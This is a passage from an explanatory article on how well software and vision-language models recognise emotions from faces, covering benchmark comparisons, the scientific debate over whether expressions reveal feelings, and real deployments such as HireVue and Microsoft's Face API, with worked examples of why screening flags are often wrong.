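A more recent product test has no human observers, but it shows how much a product's score depends on the dataset. In *Evaluating the robustness of specialized and general-purpose facial expression recognition systems*, Salas-Cáceres, Lorenzo-Navarro and colleagues (2026) tested FaceReader 10, the current version of one of the eight products, on four acted datasets. They ran the same faces through other systems, including DAN (the attention network from the cross-dataset tests) and FaceLLM (a small vision-language model trained on faces).

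| Dataset | Material | FaceReader 10 | DAN, trained on AffectNet | FaceLLM, best prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WSEFEP | Posed photographs | 96.2% | 86.7% | 74.8% |
| ADFES | Posed photographs | 98.7% | 90.9% | 78.4% |
| RAVDESS | Videos of actors speaking | 36.8% | 60.5% | 44.1% |
| CREMA-D | Videos of actors speaking | 14.9% | 48.7% | 43.5% |

The two photo collections are among the easiest of their kind. WSEFEP shows 30 people chosen from 120 applicants, partly for their acting experience, and includes only the pictures whose emotion the judges agreed on most. FaceReader's developer had also used both collections to validate the software, so the high scores confirm the manual's figures but don't show how the product handles unfamiliar material. When ADFES was new, 119 students recognised 81% of its expressions. FaceReader's 98.7% is not directly comparable, because the students watched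 videos and the software was given stills from the moment of strongest expression.

Recognition depends partly on which moment of an expression is analysed. In *Human and machine recognition of dynamic and static facial expressions*, Kim, Küster and colleagues (2023) showed stills and videos to people and ran Facet on the same material. A still from the peak of the intended emotion worked at least as well as the video, while a still from the peak of another emotion worked less well. Salas-Cáceres and colleagues took the most frequent answer over all the frames of a clip, so the mouth movements of ordinary speech could outweigh a short expression.

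The CREMA-D result probably understates FaceReader's accuracy. Random guessing among seven emotions would score about 14%, so FaceReader's answers were almost unrelated to the clips. Its F1 score for happiness was 27%, compared with at least 62% for each of the ten other systems and 84% for FaceReader on RAVDESS. A timing error could explain these low scores. The researchers joined all the clips into one file of more than half a million frames, then used time stamps to match FaceReader's answers to the clips, which average 76 frames. If the time stamps drifted by the length of a clip, each answer would be matched to a neighbouring clip. Running a few hundred clips separately would show whether this happened.

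The fall to 37% on RAVDESS is easier to believe because Salas-Cáceres and colleagues cite a 2021 study in which an earlier version, FaceReader 8, scored up to 97% on standardised photographs but 31% on film stills.

### General-purpose models on familiar photographs

A user can ask a vision-language model what emotion a face shows without first training it on the dataset's labels, which researchers call a zero-shot test. *Learning Transferable Facial Emotion Representations from Large-Scale Semantically Rich Captions* (2025) lists zero-shot accuracies on RAF-DB of 75.8% for OpenAI's GPT-4V and 71.0% for Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash. The best trained networks score 92% there, but they trained on labels from RAF-DB's own annotators. A fairer comparison is POSTER++ trained on AffectNet, which scored 75% on RAF-DB, about the same as GPT-4V. On eight-class AffectNet, the two general models scored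 only 43% and 46%.

The survey by Georgiou and colleagues reports zero-shot scores on the DFEW videos of 59.37% for Emotion-LLaMA and 20.07% for CLIP. *Reading Smiles* (2025) used part of AffectNet to compare ten general-purpose models with a network trained to recognise emotion. GPT-4o did best, and several mid-sized models matched or beat the trained network.

Fewer studies include a human baseline. *Evaluating the Performance of Large Language Models in Identifying Human Facial Emotions* tested three models on NimStim, a set of 672 photographs of 43 actors. GPT-4o was right 86% of the time, Gemini 2.0 Experimental 84% and Claude 3.5 Sonnet 74%, according to the summary in EMHIC Global's *Can AI Read Human Emotions?*. GPT-4o and Gemini matched human judges overall. Both did better than people on surprise, and GPT-4o also did better on calm and neutral faces. The models misclassified 36%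 to 52% of the fearful faces as surprised, as the JAFFE raters often did too.

These models therefore matched human accuracy on clear, posed photographs of actors. All of them are now out of date, and the results provide little evidence of how today's models would compare with people at recognising emotion from faces in ordinary life.

### One model, two prompts

Changing how researchers ask the question can move a model from complete failure to expert level. EmoNet-Face-HQ is a benchmark of 2,500 AI-generated portraits. Four psychology experts rated each portrait for 40 emotions on a scale from 0 (absent) to 7. The benchmark's creators concluded that general-purpose models were on average hardly better than random guessing. Hallmen, Deuser and colleagues (2026), in *Parsed Text Understates Vision-Language Models*, used the same portraits and ratings but changed how they asked the models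 for answers and how they read those answers.

Both groups measured agreement with weighted kappa:

$$\kappa_w = 1-\frac{\sum_{i,j}(i-j)^2\,O_{ij}}{\sum_{i,j}(i-j)^2\,E_{ij}}$$

Here $O_{ij}$ is the share of portraits that one rater scores $i$ and the other scores $j$, and $E_{ij}$ is the share that random pairing of their ratings would produce. Perfect agreement gives 1 and chance-level agreement gives 0. Because the difference between scores is squared, a disagreement between 0 and 4 counts 16 times as much as one between 4 and 5.

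The original prompt required exactly 25 emotions for every face. A model that detected only three therefore had to add 22 more, which were scored against the experts' ratings of zero. With this prompt, Gemini 2.5 Flash scored −0.001 on the five emotions that the experts agreed on most. It scored 0.432 with another of the benchmark's prompts, which gave examples and did not fix the number of emotions. Agreement between two experts was 0.468. The prompt was not the only problem, since Claude 3.7 scored zero even with the better one.

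Hallmen and colleagues then asked eleven smaller, freely downloadable models a separate question for each emotion, such as "Does this face express elation?", and recorded the probability of the answer "yes". For one portrait, a model gave elation a probability of only 1.1%, but this was higher than its figure for 84% of the portraits, and three of the four experts had seen some elation in it. The researchers used the overall distribution of the experts' ratings to convert such rankings of the portraits to the scale from 0 to 7.

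| Rater | Agreement with an individual expert |
|---|---|
| Eleven models, written ratings | 0.425 on average |
| A second expert | 0.468 |
| Eleven models, probability of "yes" | 0.553 on average |
| Three experts averaged | 0.563 |

All eleven models agreed with an expert better than a second expert did. Only one did better than the average of three experts. When the models were compared in exactly the same way as that panel, they averaged 0.543. About half of the gain over written ratings came from asking about one emotion at a time, and half from using probabilities. Hume's commercial face product, which already returns a continuous score for each emotion, agreed with an expert about as well as a second expert did, at 0.463.

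This is good evidence that the models contain more information about faces than their written answers show. But the conversion needs a large set of faces and a sample of expert ratings, so someone who uploads a single photograph and types a question won't get this accuracy. On real photographs of posed expressions, the new method helped only slightly and not with every model. The generated portraits may suit these models unusually well, because image generators are also trained on captioned pictures from the web.

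Salas-Cáceres and colleagues tried five prompts on five small models. BLIP-2 averaged 11% over the four datasets when the prompt listed the seven emotions and 32% when it asked for the person's emotion in one word. Three other models did best with prompts that listed the emotions. For most models, scores with the best and worst prompts differed by about eight points. The main results use the prompt with the highest test score for each model on each dataset, which slightly inflates the reported scores.

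Free answers also have to be translated into the dataset's classes. This study's dictionary counts "concentration" as neutral and "smug" as happy, but it counts "pain" as sad and "pained" as angry, so a model's score can depend on a word ending. The effects of prompting and training are also easy to confuse. Pandey and colleagues point out that the versions of Qwen3-VL they compared on DFEW differ in both. Their comparison therefore cannot isolate the effect of training.

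### Tests of models from 2026

AIMultiple, a technology research company, tested 12 models in 2026 on 70 labelled photographs, ten for each of seven emotions. It showed each model every picture five times and required it to pick one word from a shuffled list. Gemini 3.7 Flash scored 67%, Claude Sonnet 5 64%, Claude Fable 5 63% and GPT-5.6 Terra 62%, and the lowest score was 51%. With so few pictures, the margin of error for the top score is about 11 points, and no two models differed significantly.

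The models recognised happiness 89% of the time but anger only 22%. Some of the labels may be wrong, since 59 of the 60 answers for one photograph labelled angry were "sad". The models could also have made the same mistake because they learn from similar data. A panel of people could have shown which explanation was right, but the test didn't include one, so it also doesn't show whether a score of 67% is better or worse than a person would get on these pictures.

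In an earlier run by AIMultiple, a technical fault looked like a lack of ability. Every model the company reached through an intermediary service scored between 7% and 21%, while every model it reached directly scored between 51% and 63%. The company later repeated the test without the pictures to confirm that the models had been receiving them. Most models then scored about 14%, the level of guessing, and Claude Fable 5 declined to answer.

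Azari, Stanley and colleagues (2026), in *Chehre*, used much less familiar material. They asked 203 people to act out 40 emojis on video and transferred the movements to synthetic faces. About 30 viewers rated each of 2,111 videos on how well up to six words, such as "amazed" or "desperate", fitted it. The word with the highest average rating served as the reference answer. In July and August 2026, Gemini 2.5 Flash chose that word for 43.5% of the videos and GPT-5.6 Terra, with its reasoning switched off, for 42.7%.

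A single viewer might not do much better than these low scores, because the viewers disagreed a great deal among themselves, but the comparison has no score for a single viewer. On the 300 videos with the most agreement, the two models reached about 60% when they rated every word instead of choosing one. On the 300 most ambiguous, they reached 27% and 33%.

Azari and colleagues also told the models to answer as different kinds of people, such as someone "very friendly towards people" and submissive. Averaging GPT-5.6 Terra's ratings over 25 such characters raised its accuracy on the ambiguous videos from 33% to 44%. Averaging 25 repeats of the ordinary prompt raised it to 40%, so most of the gain came from having more answers. Averaging also improves people's accuracy, as with the three-expert panel, so a fair comparison would match a model's single answers with individual people and its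 averaged answers with groups.

Google, OpenAI and Anthropic have released newer models since these tests, and none of the results cover them. The 2026 tests also provide no human score, so they do not show whether the models tested were above or below human level.

### Pictures the model may have seen before

General-purpose models learn from web pages, which may include the test pictures. The training data could contain a stock photograph of a man frowning at a bill with the caption "angry customer", or a psychology paper that shows a NimStim face and names the expression. A correct answer would then depend partly on memory. Researchers call this contamination, and outsiders can seldom check for it because most companies do not publish their training data. The Spanish university UFV gave the same warning about classic tests of social understanding when announcing a study that used portraits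 by Velázquez instead. Famous paintings are also on the web, but the answers to the new test could not have been there before the test existed.

Contamination may have raised the NimStim scores, but it is much less likely to have raised those on *Chehre*, whose synthetic faces were new. The gap between 86% and 43% does not measure the effect of contamination, because the models, the choice of words and the clarity of the expressions also differ. To test for contamination directly, researchers could photograph new actors after the model's training had ended, using the same instructions and lighting as an old collection, and have both people and the model label the two sets. If the model's accuracy fell on the new pictures and the people's did not, memorisation would be the likely reason.

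## Studies of whether faces show what people feel

Most tests of emotion software score it against a requested pose or observers' votes, and neither depends on what the person felt. To find out whether faces show feelings, researchers need separate evidence of what the person felt. They usually ask the person, because no instrument measures a feeling such as anger directly, although people can misremember or hide what they felt.

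### How often angry people scowl, and how often a scowl means anger

A study can measure how often angry people scowl, which psychologists in this debate call reliability, and how often scowling people are angry, which they call specificity. For example, researchers could measure both by filming 1,000 moments in an office, asking the worker each time whether he or she is angry, and checking the video for scowls.

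| | Angry | Not angry | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scowling | 40 | 160 | 200 |
| Not scowling | 10 | 790 | 800 |
| Total | 50 | 950 | 1,000 |

The workers scowled in 40 of their 50 angry moments, so reliability is 80%. But only 40 of the 200 scowls came with anger, so specificity is 20%. The other 160 came from people who were concentrating or squinting at a screen. Software that detected scowls perfectly and reported each one as anger would be wrong four times out of five. If workers in another office scowled in 10 of their 50 angry moments and in only one other moment, specificity would be 91%, but the software would miss 80% of the angry moments.

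Specificity also depends on how common the emotion is:

$$P(\text{angry}\mid\text{scowl})=\frac{r\,b}{r\,b+f\,(1-b)}$$

Here $r$ is the share of angry moments with a scowl, $f$ is the share of non-angry moments with a scowl, and $b$ is the share of all moments that are angry. In the table, $r$ is 0.80, $f$ is about 0.17 and $b$ is 0.05. At a complaints desk where people were angry half the time, the same $r$ and $f$ would give a specificity of 83%.

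Incentives also affect when people smile. In 2020 a Canon subsidiary set doors at its Beijing office to open when someone grinned, according to Northeastern Global News' *AI can read your face. But are your feelings an open book?* (2026). People at those doors had a reason to smile whatever their mood, so a smile there was poor evidence of happiness.

### Basic and constructed emotions

Paul Ekman's basic emotion theory holds that anger, fear and a few other emotions evolved with their own typical facial movements, called prototypes. The theory allows for variation through display rules, which are learned habits of managing one's expression. An angry waiter who smiles at a rude customer is following such a rule, which the theory treats as separate from the anger. Tcherkassof and Dupré (2020) write in *The emotion–facial expression link* that, on this view, recognising an emotion does not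 depend on who is looking.

The psychologist Lisa Feldman Barrett proposes instead that the brain constructs each emotion to fit the situation. "Anger" is then a name for a varied collection of episodes, and people's facial expressions vary with them. One angry person scowls, another laughs, and a third keeps a blank face in front of the boss. Barrett considers this variation part of the emotion itself, so she does not expect to find a standard angry face underneath it.

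The two sides are closer than they were in the 1970s. Dacher Keltner and Daniel Cordaro, who defend basic emotion theory in Emotion Researcher's *Debate*, accept that some emotions have no distinct facial expression. They also look for signals in gaze, voice, head movement, posture and touch. Recent versions of the theory include about twenty expressions. Much of the remaining dispute is about how closely facial expressions and feelings correspond, which researchers can measure.

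### The 2019 review and the 2021 meta-analysis

The Association for Psychological Science asked five scientists with differing views to review the evidence. They spent two years on more than 1,000 studies, according to the association's *Members in the Media*. In *Emotional Expressions Reconsidered* (Barrett, Adolphs and colleagues, 2019), they concluded that people smile when happy and scowl when angry more often than chance would predict, but that people express the same emotion differently across cultures and situations, and even within a single situation. They also found that similar facial movements accompany several emotions, or none. They identified three shortcomings in the evidence (limited reliability, lack of specificity and limited generalisability), and the same three terms later appeared in European law.

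The review's best-known figure is how often people scowl when they are angry. Le Mau, Hoemann and colleagues (2021) give it as about 30% of the time in *Professional actors demonstrate variability, not stereotypical expressions, when portraying emotional states*. Pocket's article for general readers, *Facial expressions do not reveal emotions*, puts the rate at about 35% for people in urban cultures, including partial scowls.

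These researchers call a rate of 20% to 39% weak reliability and a rate of 70% or more strong. Basic emotion researchers first proposed those thresholds for a different task, in which people choose a word for a photograph. The thresholds may not suit studies of how people produce expressions, so the rates themselves are more useful than the word "weak".

Durán and Fernández-Dols (2021), in *Do Emotions Result in their Predicted Facial Expressions?*, combined earlier studies of the six classic emotions in three meta-analyses.

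| Measurement | Average |
|---|---|
| How often the full expected expression accompanied the emotion | 0.13 |
| How often the full expression or part of it did | 0.23 |
| Correlation between the strength of the reported emotion and of the expected expression | 0.30 |

The complete expression appeared in about one case in eight. The link between emotion and expression was strongest for disgust and weakest for surprise, and it varied between samples. Durán and Fernández-Dols concluded that the six emotions do not reliably occur with their expected faces. The first two averages measure only reliability, not how often the same faces appear without the emotion. Laboratory emotions are also mild, because ethics boards limit how strongly researchers can provoke volunteers, and stronger feelings might show more.

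### Whether a correlation of 0.30 is large

Other psychologists drew the opposite conclusion from the same numbers. Witkower, Rule and Tracy (2023), in *Emotions do reliably co-occur with predicted facial signals*, pointed out that the association is about 1.5 times the average effect in social psychology and larger than 76% of the effects that earlier meta-analyses in social and personality psychology had found. They argued that it would be larger still if Durán and Fernández-Dols had counted studies of amusement as studies of happiness and had included studies that follow the same person over time in the main analyses.

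The second of these omissions could matter a lot. Suppose Anna grins at everything and Ben hardly moves his face. Ben may smile less when he is delighted than Anna does when she is mildly amused. A comparison across people would then find a weak link between smiling and amusement, even if each of them smiles more when more amused. Software could perhaps use this link within each person if it had a record of their usual expressions, but not if it had only one photograph of a stranger.

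Erika Rosenberg and Ekman published early evidence of such a link in 1994. People watched emotional films and reported what they had felt from moment to moment. They were more likely to show the expected expression at moments for which they reported the emotion than at other times. Emotion Researcher's *Moving on from the Basic Emotion Theory of Facial Expressions* objects that the result did not hold for a second clip, that the analysis left out two of the four clips, and that the 1994 paper did not specify exactly which expressions counted.

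Measurement error also weakens an observed correlation. If $\rho$ is the true correlation and $R_x$ and $R_y$ are the shares of each measure's variation that are not error, the observed correlation is

$$r=\rho\sqrt{R_x R_y}$$

If these shares were 0.6 for self-reports and 0.8 for facial coding, an observed correlation of 0.30 would correspond to a true correlation of about 0.43.

To see what such a number means for judging individuals, take two people at random and guess that the one with the stronger expression has the stronger feeling. If both measures follow a joint bell curve, the guess is right with probability

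$$\frac{1}{2}+\frac{\arcsin r}{\pi}$$

This is 60% for a correlation of 0.30 and 64% for 0.43, compared with 50% for a coin toss. A link of this size is valuable to a psychologist comparing the averages of two large groups, but of little help to a manager looking at one employee's face. Witkower and colleagues are right that the association is real and sizeable by the standards of their field, but those standards were not designed for reading individuals.

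An online essay, *Lisa Feldman Barrett versus Paul Ekman on facial expressions & basic emotions*, argues that correlations above zero and below one refute the extreme version of each position. It proposes that people have inborn expressive behaviours, controlled by the hypothalamus and brainstem, as well as emotion concepts that the cortex learns. The correlations are compatible with this proposal, but also with several other mixtures.

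### Actors with a scene to play

Many studies of expression give volunteers a single line, such as "You have been insulted, and you are very angry about it", and ask them to make the matching face. Le Mau and colleagues thought such short prompts encouraged stereotypes. They instead used two books by the photographer Howard Schatz, who had given professional actors detailed scenes. In one, a biker leaves a bar just as a man in a Porsche backs into his motorcycle.

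The researchers used 604 of the photographs. A group of 839 people read the scenes without seeing the faces and rated how strongly each scene evoked each of 13 emotions. The highest-rated emotion became the scene's category. Three experts coded the actors' facial movements by eye because they had found that automatic programs systematically miscoded some movements.

To compare a face with an expected expression, Le Mau and colleagues used a match score:

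$$m=\frac{2\times\text{number of shared action units}}{\text{total number of action units in the two}}$$

One published pattern for anger is 4+5+7+23: a lowered brow, raised upper eyelids, tightened eyelids and tightened lips. The face of the man reading the bill, 4+23+24, shares units 4 and 23 with this pattern and scores 4/7, or 0.57. The study treated 0.4 as a moderate match, so by this rule his face counts as angry while he is adding up the drinks.

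For most emotions, the typical match was below 0.4. It was 0.50 for happiness and 0.44 for both fear and surprise. Awe reached 0.63, but on only two scenes. Actors scowled in about 30% of the anger scenes, and about half of all scowls came from scenes of other emotions. Keeping only the 444 most intense scenes did not improve the match and made the expressions less specific. The average share of matching faces that belonged to other emotions rose from 58% to 77%, perhaps because the intense scenes tended to evoke several emotions at once.

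Le Mau and colleagues then had a program group the scenes by their emotion ratings, without using the 13 categories, and kept the grouping in which the faces were most consistent. It had 80 groups, and the faces in 34 of them were at least moderately consistent. One group's faces resembled the expected expression for fear and another's resembled a mixture of fear and surprise, but the rest did not resemble the usual expressions. The evidence for consistency is weaker than the count of 34 suggests, because ten of the twelve most consistent groups contained only two to four faces, and a search through so many small groups will find some consistent ones by luck.

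Scowls were still informative. Anger scenes made up 128 of the 604, or 21%. If actors scowled in 30% of them, that is about 38 scowls, and an equal number in the other 476 scenes is a rate of 8%. At these rates, a scowl was nearly four times as common in anger scenes as in the others, and seeing one raised the probability of anger from 21% to about 50%. In an office where people are angry 5% of the time, the same rates would put the probability of anger after a scowl at only 16%.

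The photographs show how skilled people portray emotion, which may differ from how people's faces move during a real quarrel. Detailed scenes also tend to elicit more varied expressions than one-line prompts, which tend to elicit stereotyped ones.

### The evidence for shared expressions

Ekman's case began with experiments in which people in several countries matched faces to emotion words and showed strong agreement. He and Friesen also tested the Fore of Papua New Guinea, who had seen little Western media, by telling them a short story and asking which face fitted it. Researchers have since repeated the basic result more than a hundred times. If people with little contact with each other read the same face in the same way, a common origin is a natural explanation. Basic emotion theorists add that a signal and the ability to read it would probably have evolved together.

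Developers of emotion software rely on this work. Jamróz and colleagues cite universal recognition as a reason such systems can work across populations. But the matching task measures which emotion people see in posed faces, and people everywhere could agree on what an angry face looks like even if angry people seldom make that face. The list of emotion words also helps them agree. Maria Gendron and colleagues asked Himba people in Namibia to sort faces into piles without giving them any emotion words, and the piles did not match those made by people in the United States.

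Alan Cowen and colleagues studied 6 million videos from 144 countries instead of using posed faces or questionnaires. Their 2021 study used deep networks to look for 16 types of facial expression in the videos and to test whether each type appeared in particular contexts (abstract reproduced in Bownds, 2020, *Sixteen facial expressions occur in similar contexts worldwide*). Each expression was associated with its own set of contexts, such as weddings, fireworks or sporting competitions, and these associations were 70% preserved across 12 world regions. Regions differed in how often people made each expression, depending on which contexts were most prominent there.

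This is some of the strongest evidence for shared patterns of expression, because it covers far more people and situations than any laboratory study. The 70% measures how similar the associations are from region to region, not how often people who smile are happy.

Jeffrey Brooks, Keltner, Cowen and colleagues returned to people's own interpretations in a 2024 study. They had 5,833 people in six countries imitate expressions from photographs and rate, in their own languages, what each one meant. They then trained a network to predict those meanings from the facial movements and found 28 dimensions, 21 of which showed strong evidence of universality. This addresses the complaint that English speakers supplied all the labels. But because the participants were copying the expressions, the study still measures only what people think a face means.

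### What a network trained on labels can show

A network trained on human labels is useful for comparing regions of the world because it applies the same rule to every face. If it finds more "joy" at weddings than at football matches in both Brazil and Japan, local differences between annotators cannot have produced the result. Faces, or something else visible in the face region, must differ between weddings and matches in similar ways in both countries. Either way, the finding counts against the idea that each culture invents its expressions from nothing.

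A network trained on photographs that people labelled with emotions cannot determine how someone feels. If wedding guests in one country smile because they are happy, and guests in another smile because custom demands it, the network will score both as joyful. Some expressions may also have a physical cause. People watching fireworks tilt their heads back and open their mouths, so a network trained on photographs labelled "awe" could give them a high score for awe even if they were bored.

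The training labels also determine which expressions a network can report. A network with 16 outputs describes every face in terms of 16 expressions, whether or not people in a given region would divide expressions that way. The benchmark networks are limited in the same way. A score of 92% on RAF-DB shows that a network can reproduce a division into seven classes, but networks can learn many other divisions too.

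### Assumptions built into the analysis

Late in 2026, Barrett and colleagues argued in *Trends in Cognitive Sciences* that machine-learning studies from both camps had reproduced the assumptions of the researchers who ran them. Scientists had hoped that AI would settle how many emotions there are and whether each has its own facial expression. Northeastern Global News reports Barrett's explanation of why it hasn't.

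A study of brain activity illustrates the problem. Earlier researchers had reported links between brain patterns and 34 emotion categories, using ratings averaged over a group. Westlin, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Theory-Laden Observations in the Brain Basis of Emotional Experience*, reanalysed the data with a method that made few assumptions about how the patterns would vary. They did not recover the original links and found large differences between individuals.

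A study that starts from averages can hardly detect individual differences, because averaging removes them before the analysis begins. A method designed to detect variation can find too much of it, because noise also looks like variation. Barrett co-wrote the reanalysis, which also produced the result its authors had predicted. Westlin and colleagues recommend testing a hypothesis with several methods before taking it seriously, which is a fair standard for both sides.

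Lin, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating the Structure of Emotion*, note that theories of emotion range from two dimensions to more than twenty categories, and trace part of the disagreement to how researchers collect and analyse their data. Campolo makes the historical point that machine learning changes the categories it borrows from psychology. Once "anger" is a label in the training data, developers can treat a scowl as a sign of anger without measuring whether the person feels angry.

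### Networks tested on self-reports

The Hume-Reaction dataset tests felt emotion more directly, because the people in the videos supplied the labels. They filmed themselves watching emotional clips and rated how strongly they had felt each of seven emotions, including amusement, disgust and fear. A network's score is the correlation between its predictions and these ratings, averaged over the seven emotions. The best test score in the 2026 survey by Georgiou and colleagues is 0.53, from a network that uses video.

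A correlation of 0.53 accounts for about 28% of the variation in the ratings and is clearly higher than the meta-analysis's average of 0.30. In the guessing game with two people, a network with this correlation would pick the one with the stronger feeling 68% of the time. A network can learn from any movement that predicts the ratings, such as a flinch or a turn of the head, while the meta-analysis counted only the expected expressions. Faces and heads may therefore reveal more about feelings than the textbook expressions do, which is a point in favour of end-to-end training.

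Some of the 0.53 could come from identifying which clip people were watching. If many people watched the same clip, a network might recognise it from the typical timing of their reactions and predict its usual rating. It would then do well without detecting that one viewer found the clip funny and another tedious. Comparing predictions only among people who had watched the same clip would remove this advantage.

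Results can be much worse when the feeling doesn't clearly match one of the usual emotion categories. *Facial Emotion Recognition does not detect feeling unsafe in automated driving* (2025) found that software could not tell from passengers' faces that they felt unsafe. Fear is the closest category, but a passenger can distrust a car's braking without looking frightened.

### What context, voice and words add

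People rarely judge a face alone, and the study of actors by Le Mau and colleagues measured how much the situation affects their judgements. One group of 842 people rated the faces without the scenes, and another 845 rated each face together with its scene. Ratings of the scene alone predicted the combined ratings better than ratings of the face alone did, with median correlations of 0.84 and 0.66. Anger was the only emotion for which the face contributed at least as much as the scene.

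A written scene can state that a woman's lover has rejected her, which no face could convey, so it is unsurprising that the scene influenced observers more than the face did. These figures also describe only what observers concluded, because nobody knows what the actors felt.

There is less evidence on the voice. On the film clips in DFEW, the best network that also uses sound scores 77.5%, compared with 76.0% for S2D, which uses only the pictures. The two networks differ in other ways, so the 1.5-point gap is only a rough guide to how much sound helps. The scores again measure agreement with annotators' votes, and the voice might help more in judging what someone felt. Keltner and Cordaro's version of basic emotion theory gives a reason to expect this, because it treats the face as one of several signals.

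Adding context can also make a system seem better at reading faces than it is. A language model given the sentence "his lover rejected him" will answer "sad" without using the photograph. To measure what the face contributes, researchers would have to test the system on the context alone, the face alone and both together, and compare each set of answers with what the people photographed reported feeling.

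## Emotion recognition systems in use and the rules on them

### Hiring interviews at HireVue

Whether a face shows what a person feels matters most when someone acts on the label, as employers do when they choose whom to interview. HireVue, a company in Salt Lake City, sells video interview software that for a time scored job applicants partly on their faces. *HireVue Discontinues Facial Analysis Screening* (Maurer, 2021) describes algorithms that assigned traits and qualities to applicants' facial expressions. According to EPIC (2021), a US privacy group, HireVue claimed that its tools could measure "cognitive ability", "psychological traits", "emotional intelligence" and "social aptitudes". Such claims go well beyond recognising a smile, because they hold only if a person's expressions in one interview also predict their behaviour at work.

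ORCAA (2021), an auditing firm that HireVue hired, describes an assessment in which the company's software used recorded answers and the results of psychometric games to score applicants on eight competencies, such as communication and dependability. The scores determined the applicants' ranking. The highest-ranked applicants went on to an in-person interview, the lowest-ranked were rejected, and a human reviewer looked at those in between. HireVue's chief executive, Kevin Parker, said that only about 20% of customers used the predictive scoring, according to Fortune's *HireVue drops facial monitoring amid A.I. algorithm audit* (2021). The others had people review the videos.

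In November 2019, EPIC complained to the US Federal Trade Commission that HireVue judged applicants by "an opaque, proprietary algorithm", and accused the company of falsely denying that it used facial recognition (EPIC, *In re HireVue*). HireVue removed visual analysis from its new assessments early in 2020 and announced the change in January 2021. The company's reason, given by Zuloaga (2021) in *Industry leadership*, was that for most jobs visual analysis correlated far less with job performance than other parts of the assessment did, and added no significant predictive power to an analysis of the applicant's words.

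HireVue's announcement is useful evidence against facial scoring because the company had sold it. But the announcement gives no correlations or error rates, and it concerns job performance rather than emotion. HireVue also quoted ORCAA's conclusion that the assessments "work as advertised with regard to fairness and bias issues". ORCAA cautioned that its work "was not a comprehensive audit" and applied only to the one use it had examined. A finding about fairness also does not show whether the scores predict anything, since tossing a coin would treat every group of applicants alike.

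### Microsoft's withdrawal of emotion scores

Microsoft sold emotion scores through its Face API, a service that analysed pictures sent by other companies' programs. In June 2022 it closed the feature to new customers and gave existing ones a year to stop using it. In *Responsible AI investments and safeguards for facial recognition*, Microsoft cites privacy concerns and says that there is no agreed definition of "emotions" and that the link between expression and emotional state cannot be generalised across uses, regions and groups of people. It also warns that customers could use the scores to stereotype people or unfairly deny them services.

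The announcement contains no accuracy figures for emotion recognition. Outside researchers, including Dupré and colleagues and Rhue, had been able to test the service because anyone with access could submit pictures and examine the results.

Microsoft kept the retired capabilities for accessibility tools such as Seeing AI, which describes objects for people with visual impairments (Fortune, 2022). Emotional AI Lab's *Statement about Microsoft's new "Responsible AI Standard"* stresses that the company's wording covers only "open-ended API access". Closing that access prevents many misuses but also ends the kind of outside testing that revealed the service's errors.

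### A bank's calls and the products of 2026

According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under EU AI Act*, the Hungarian data protection authority found in 2022 that Budapest Bank had broken several principles of European data protection law by using AI to analyse emotions in the voices of customers and employees. It ordered the bank to stop analysing emotions in voice recordings, and stressed that employees are vulnerable because they are subordinate to their employer. The case concerned voices, but the same argument applies to analysing employees' faces through a webcam.

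Companies continue to develop products for schools and offices. *当AI开始捕捉人类情绪，多模态情感识别步入物理世界* (2026), a report by the Chinese business news outlet Yicai (第一财经), describes a teaching agent shown at the World AI Conference in July. The agent tracks the learner's mood through speech, and its developer wants it to adjust its wording and pace to match. The reporter found that noise and chance expressions made emotion readings at the conference less stable and less accurate.

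A month earlier, IANS's *AI and robotics will deepen human-machine understanding* (2026) described Cloud Brain, which uses facial expressions, eye movements and body language to judge whether a person is focused, tired, stressed, relaxed or happy. Its developers suggest using it in workplace management and education, among other fields. Neither article reports an error rate or an outside test. Both products were on display at trade events, so the articles are evidence of what developers want to sell, not of how well the products work in a classroom.

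### Why most flags can be wrong

Suppose a college screens 1,000 students for distress, and 20 of them are distressed. The software correctly classifies 90% of the distressed students and 90% of the others.

| | Distressed | Not distressed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 18 | 98 | 116 |
| Not flagged | 2 | 882 | 884 |
| Total | 20 | 980 | 1,000 |

The software flags 116 students, of whom 18 are distressed, so about 84% of its flags are wrong. There are 49 times as many calm students as distressed ones, so wrongly flagging 10% of the calm students produces far more flags than correctly flagging 90% of the distressed ones. For half of the flags to be right, the software would have to classify 98.2% of the calm students correctly. A program that never flagged anyone would have a higher overall accuracy, at 98%.

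Still, a flagged student has a 15.5% chance of being distressed, compared with 2% for a student picked at random. If tutors respond by quietly asking flagged students how they are, reaching 18 distressed students may justify 98 unnecessary conversations. But if the college suspends flagged students or informs their parents, the software does much more harm than good.

The accuracy of repeated screening depends on why the errors occur. If each day's errors were independent, the software would flag 41% of the calm students at least once in five days. The college could then require flags on two days running, which would leave about 16 distressed students and ten calm ones, so 62% of the double flags would be right. But errors often have lasting causes. If the software classifies a student's resting face as sad, it will flag that student every day, and a second flag adds no information.

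A benchmark score does not provide the numbers needed for this table. It is an average over a test set with its own mix of emotions, and it usually counts only the network's most probable label. A screening system instead needs a cut-off, such as flagging everyone with a distress score above 0.3. With a lower cut-off, the system finds more distressed people but also flags more calm ones. The students' faces would also come from a different source than the benchmark images, and benchmark labels don't record whether anyone was distressed.

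### What a field evaluation would need

To measure the error rate in use, evaluators must first decide what the label means. "Distressed" could mean that a student reports feeling distressed that day, or that a clinician would diagnose a problem. Evaluators then need that information for both flagged and unflagged students. Whoever collects it should not know the software's output, because a counsellor who knows about a flag may look harder for signs of distress.

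Evaluators who interview only the 116 flagged students can learn that 18 flags were right, but not how many distressed students the software missed. Interviewing a small sample of the others as well hardly helps. If the evaluators interviewed 100 of the 884 unflagged students, there would be a 79% chance that they interviewed neither of the two who were distressed, and they might then conclude that the software misses nobody.

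Because few students are distressed, the study must also be large. Estimating a 90% detection rate to within ten points takes about 35 distressed students, by the margin-of-error formula. If 2% of students are distressed, that means assessing about 1,750 students. Estimating the rate to within five points means assessing about 6,900. To compare groups, a study needs that many students in each group.

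Employers who use hiring software can't observe how well rejected applicants would have done the job, so they learn little about low scorers if they compare scores with performance only among the people they hired. To check the software, a company could hire some applicants regardless of their scores, or score existing employees without acting on the results, though employees may behave differently when a test has no consequences.

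A field evaluation also needs to compare the software with what people would have done without it. If tutors who know their students find 15 of the 20 distressed ones and wrongly worry about 30 others, software that finds 18 and wrongly flags 98 looks much less impressive. The evaluators also need to record the software version, the cut-off and the camera set-up, because their results apply only to that combination.

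### What people outside the company can't check

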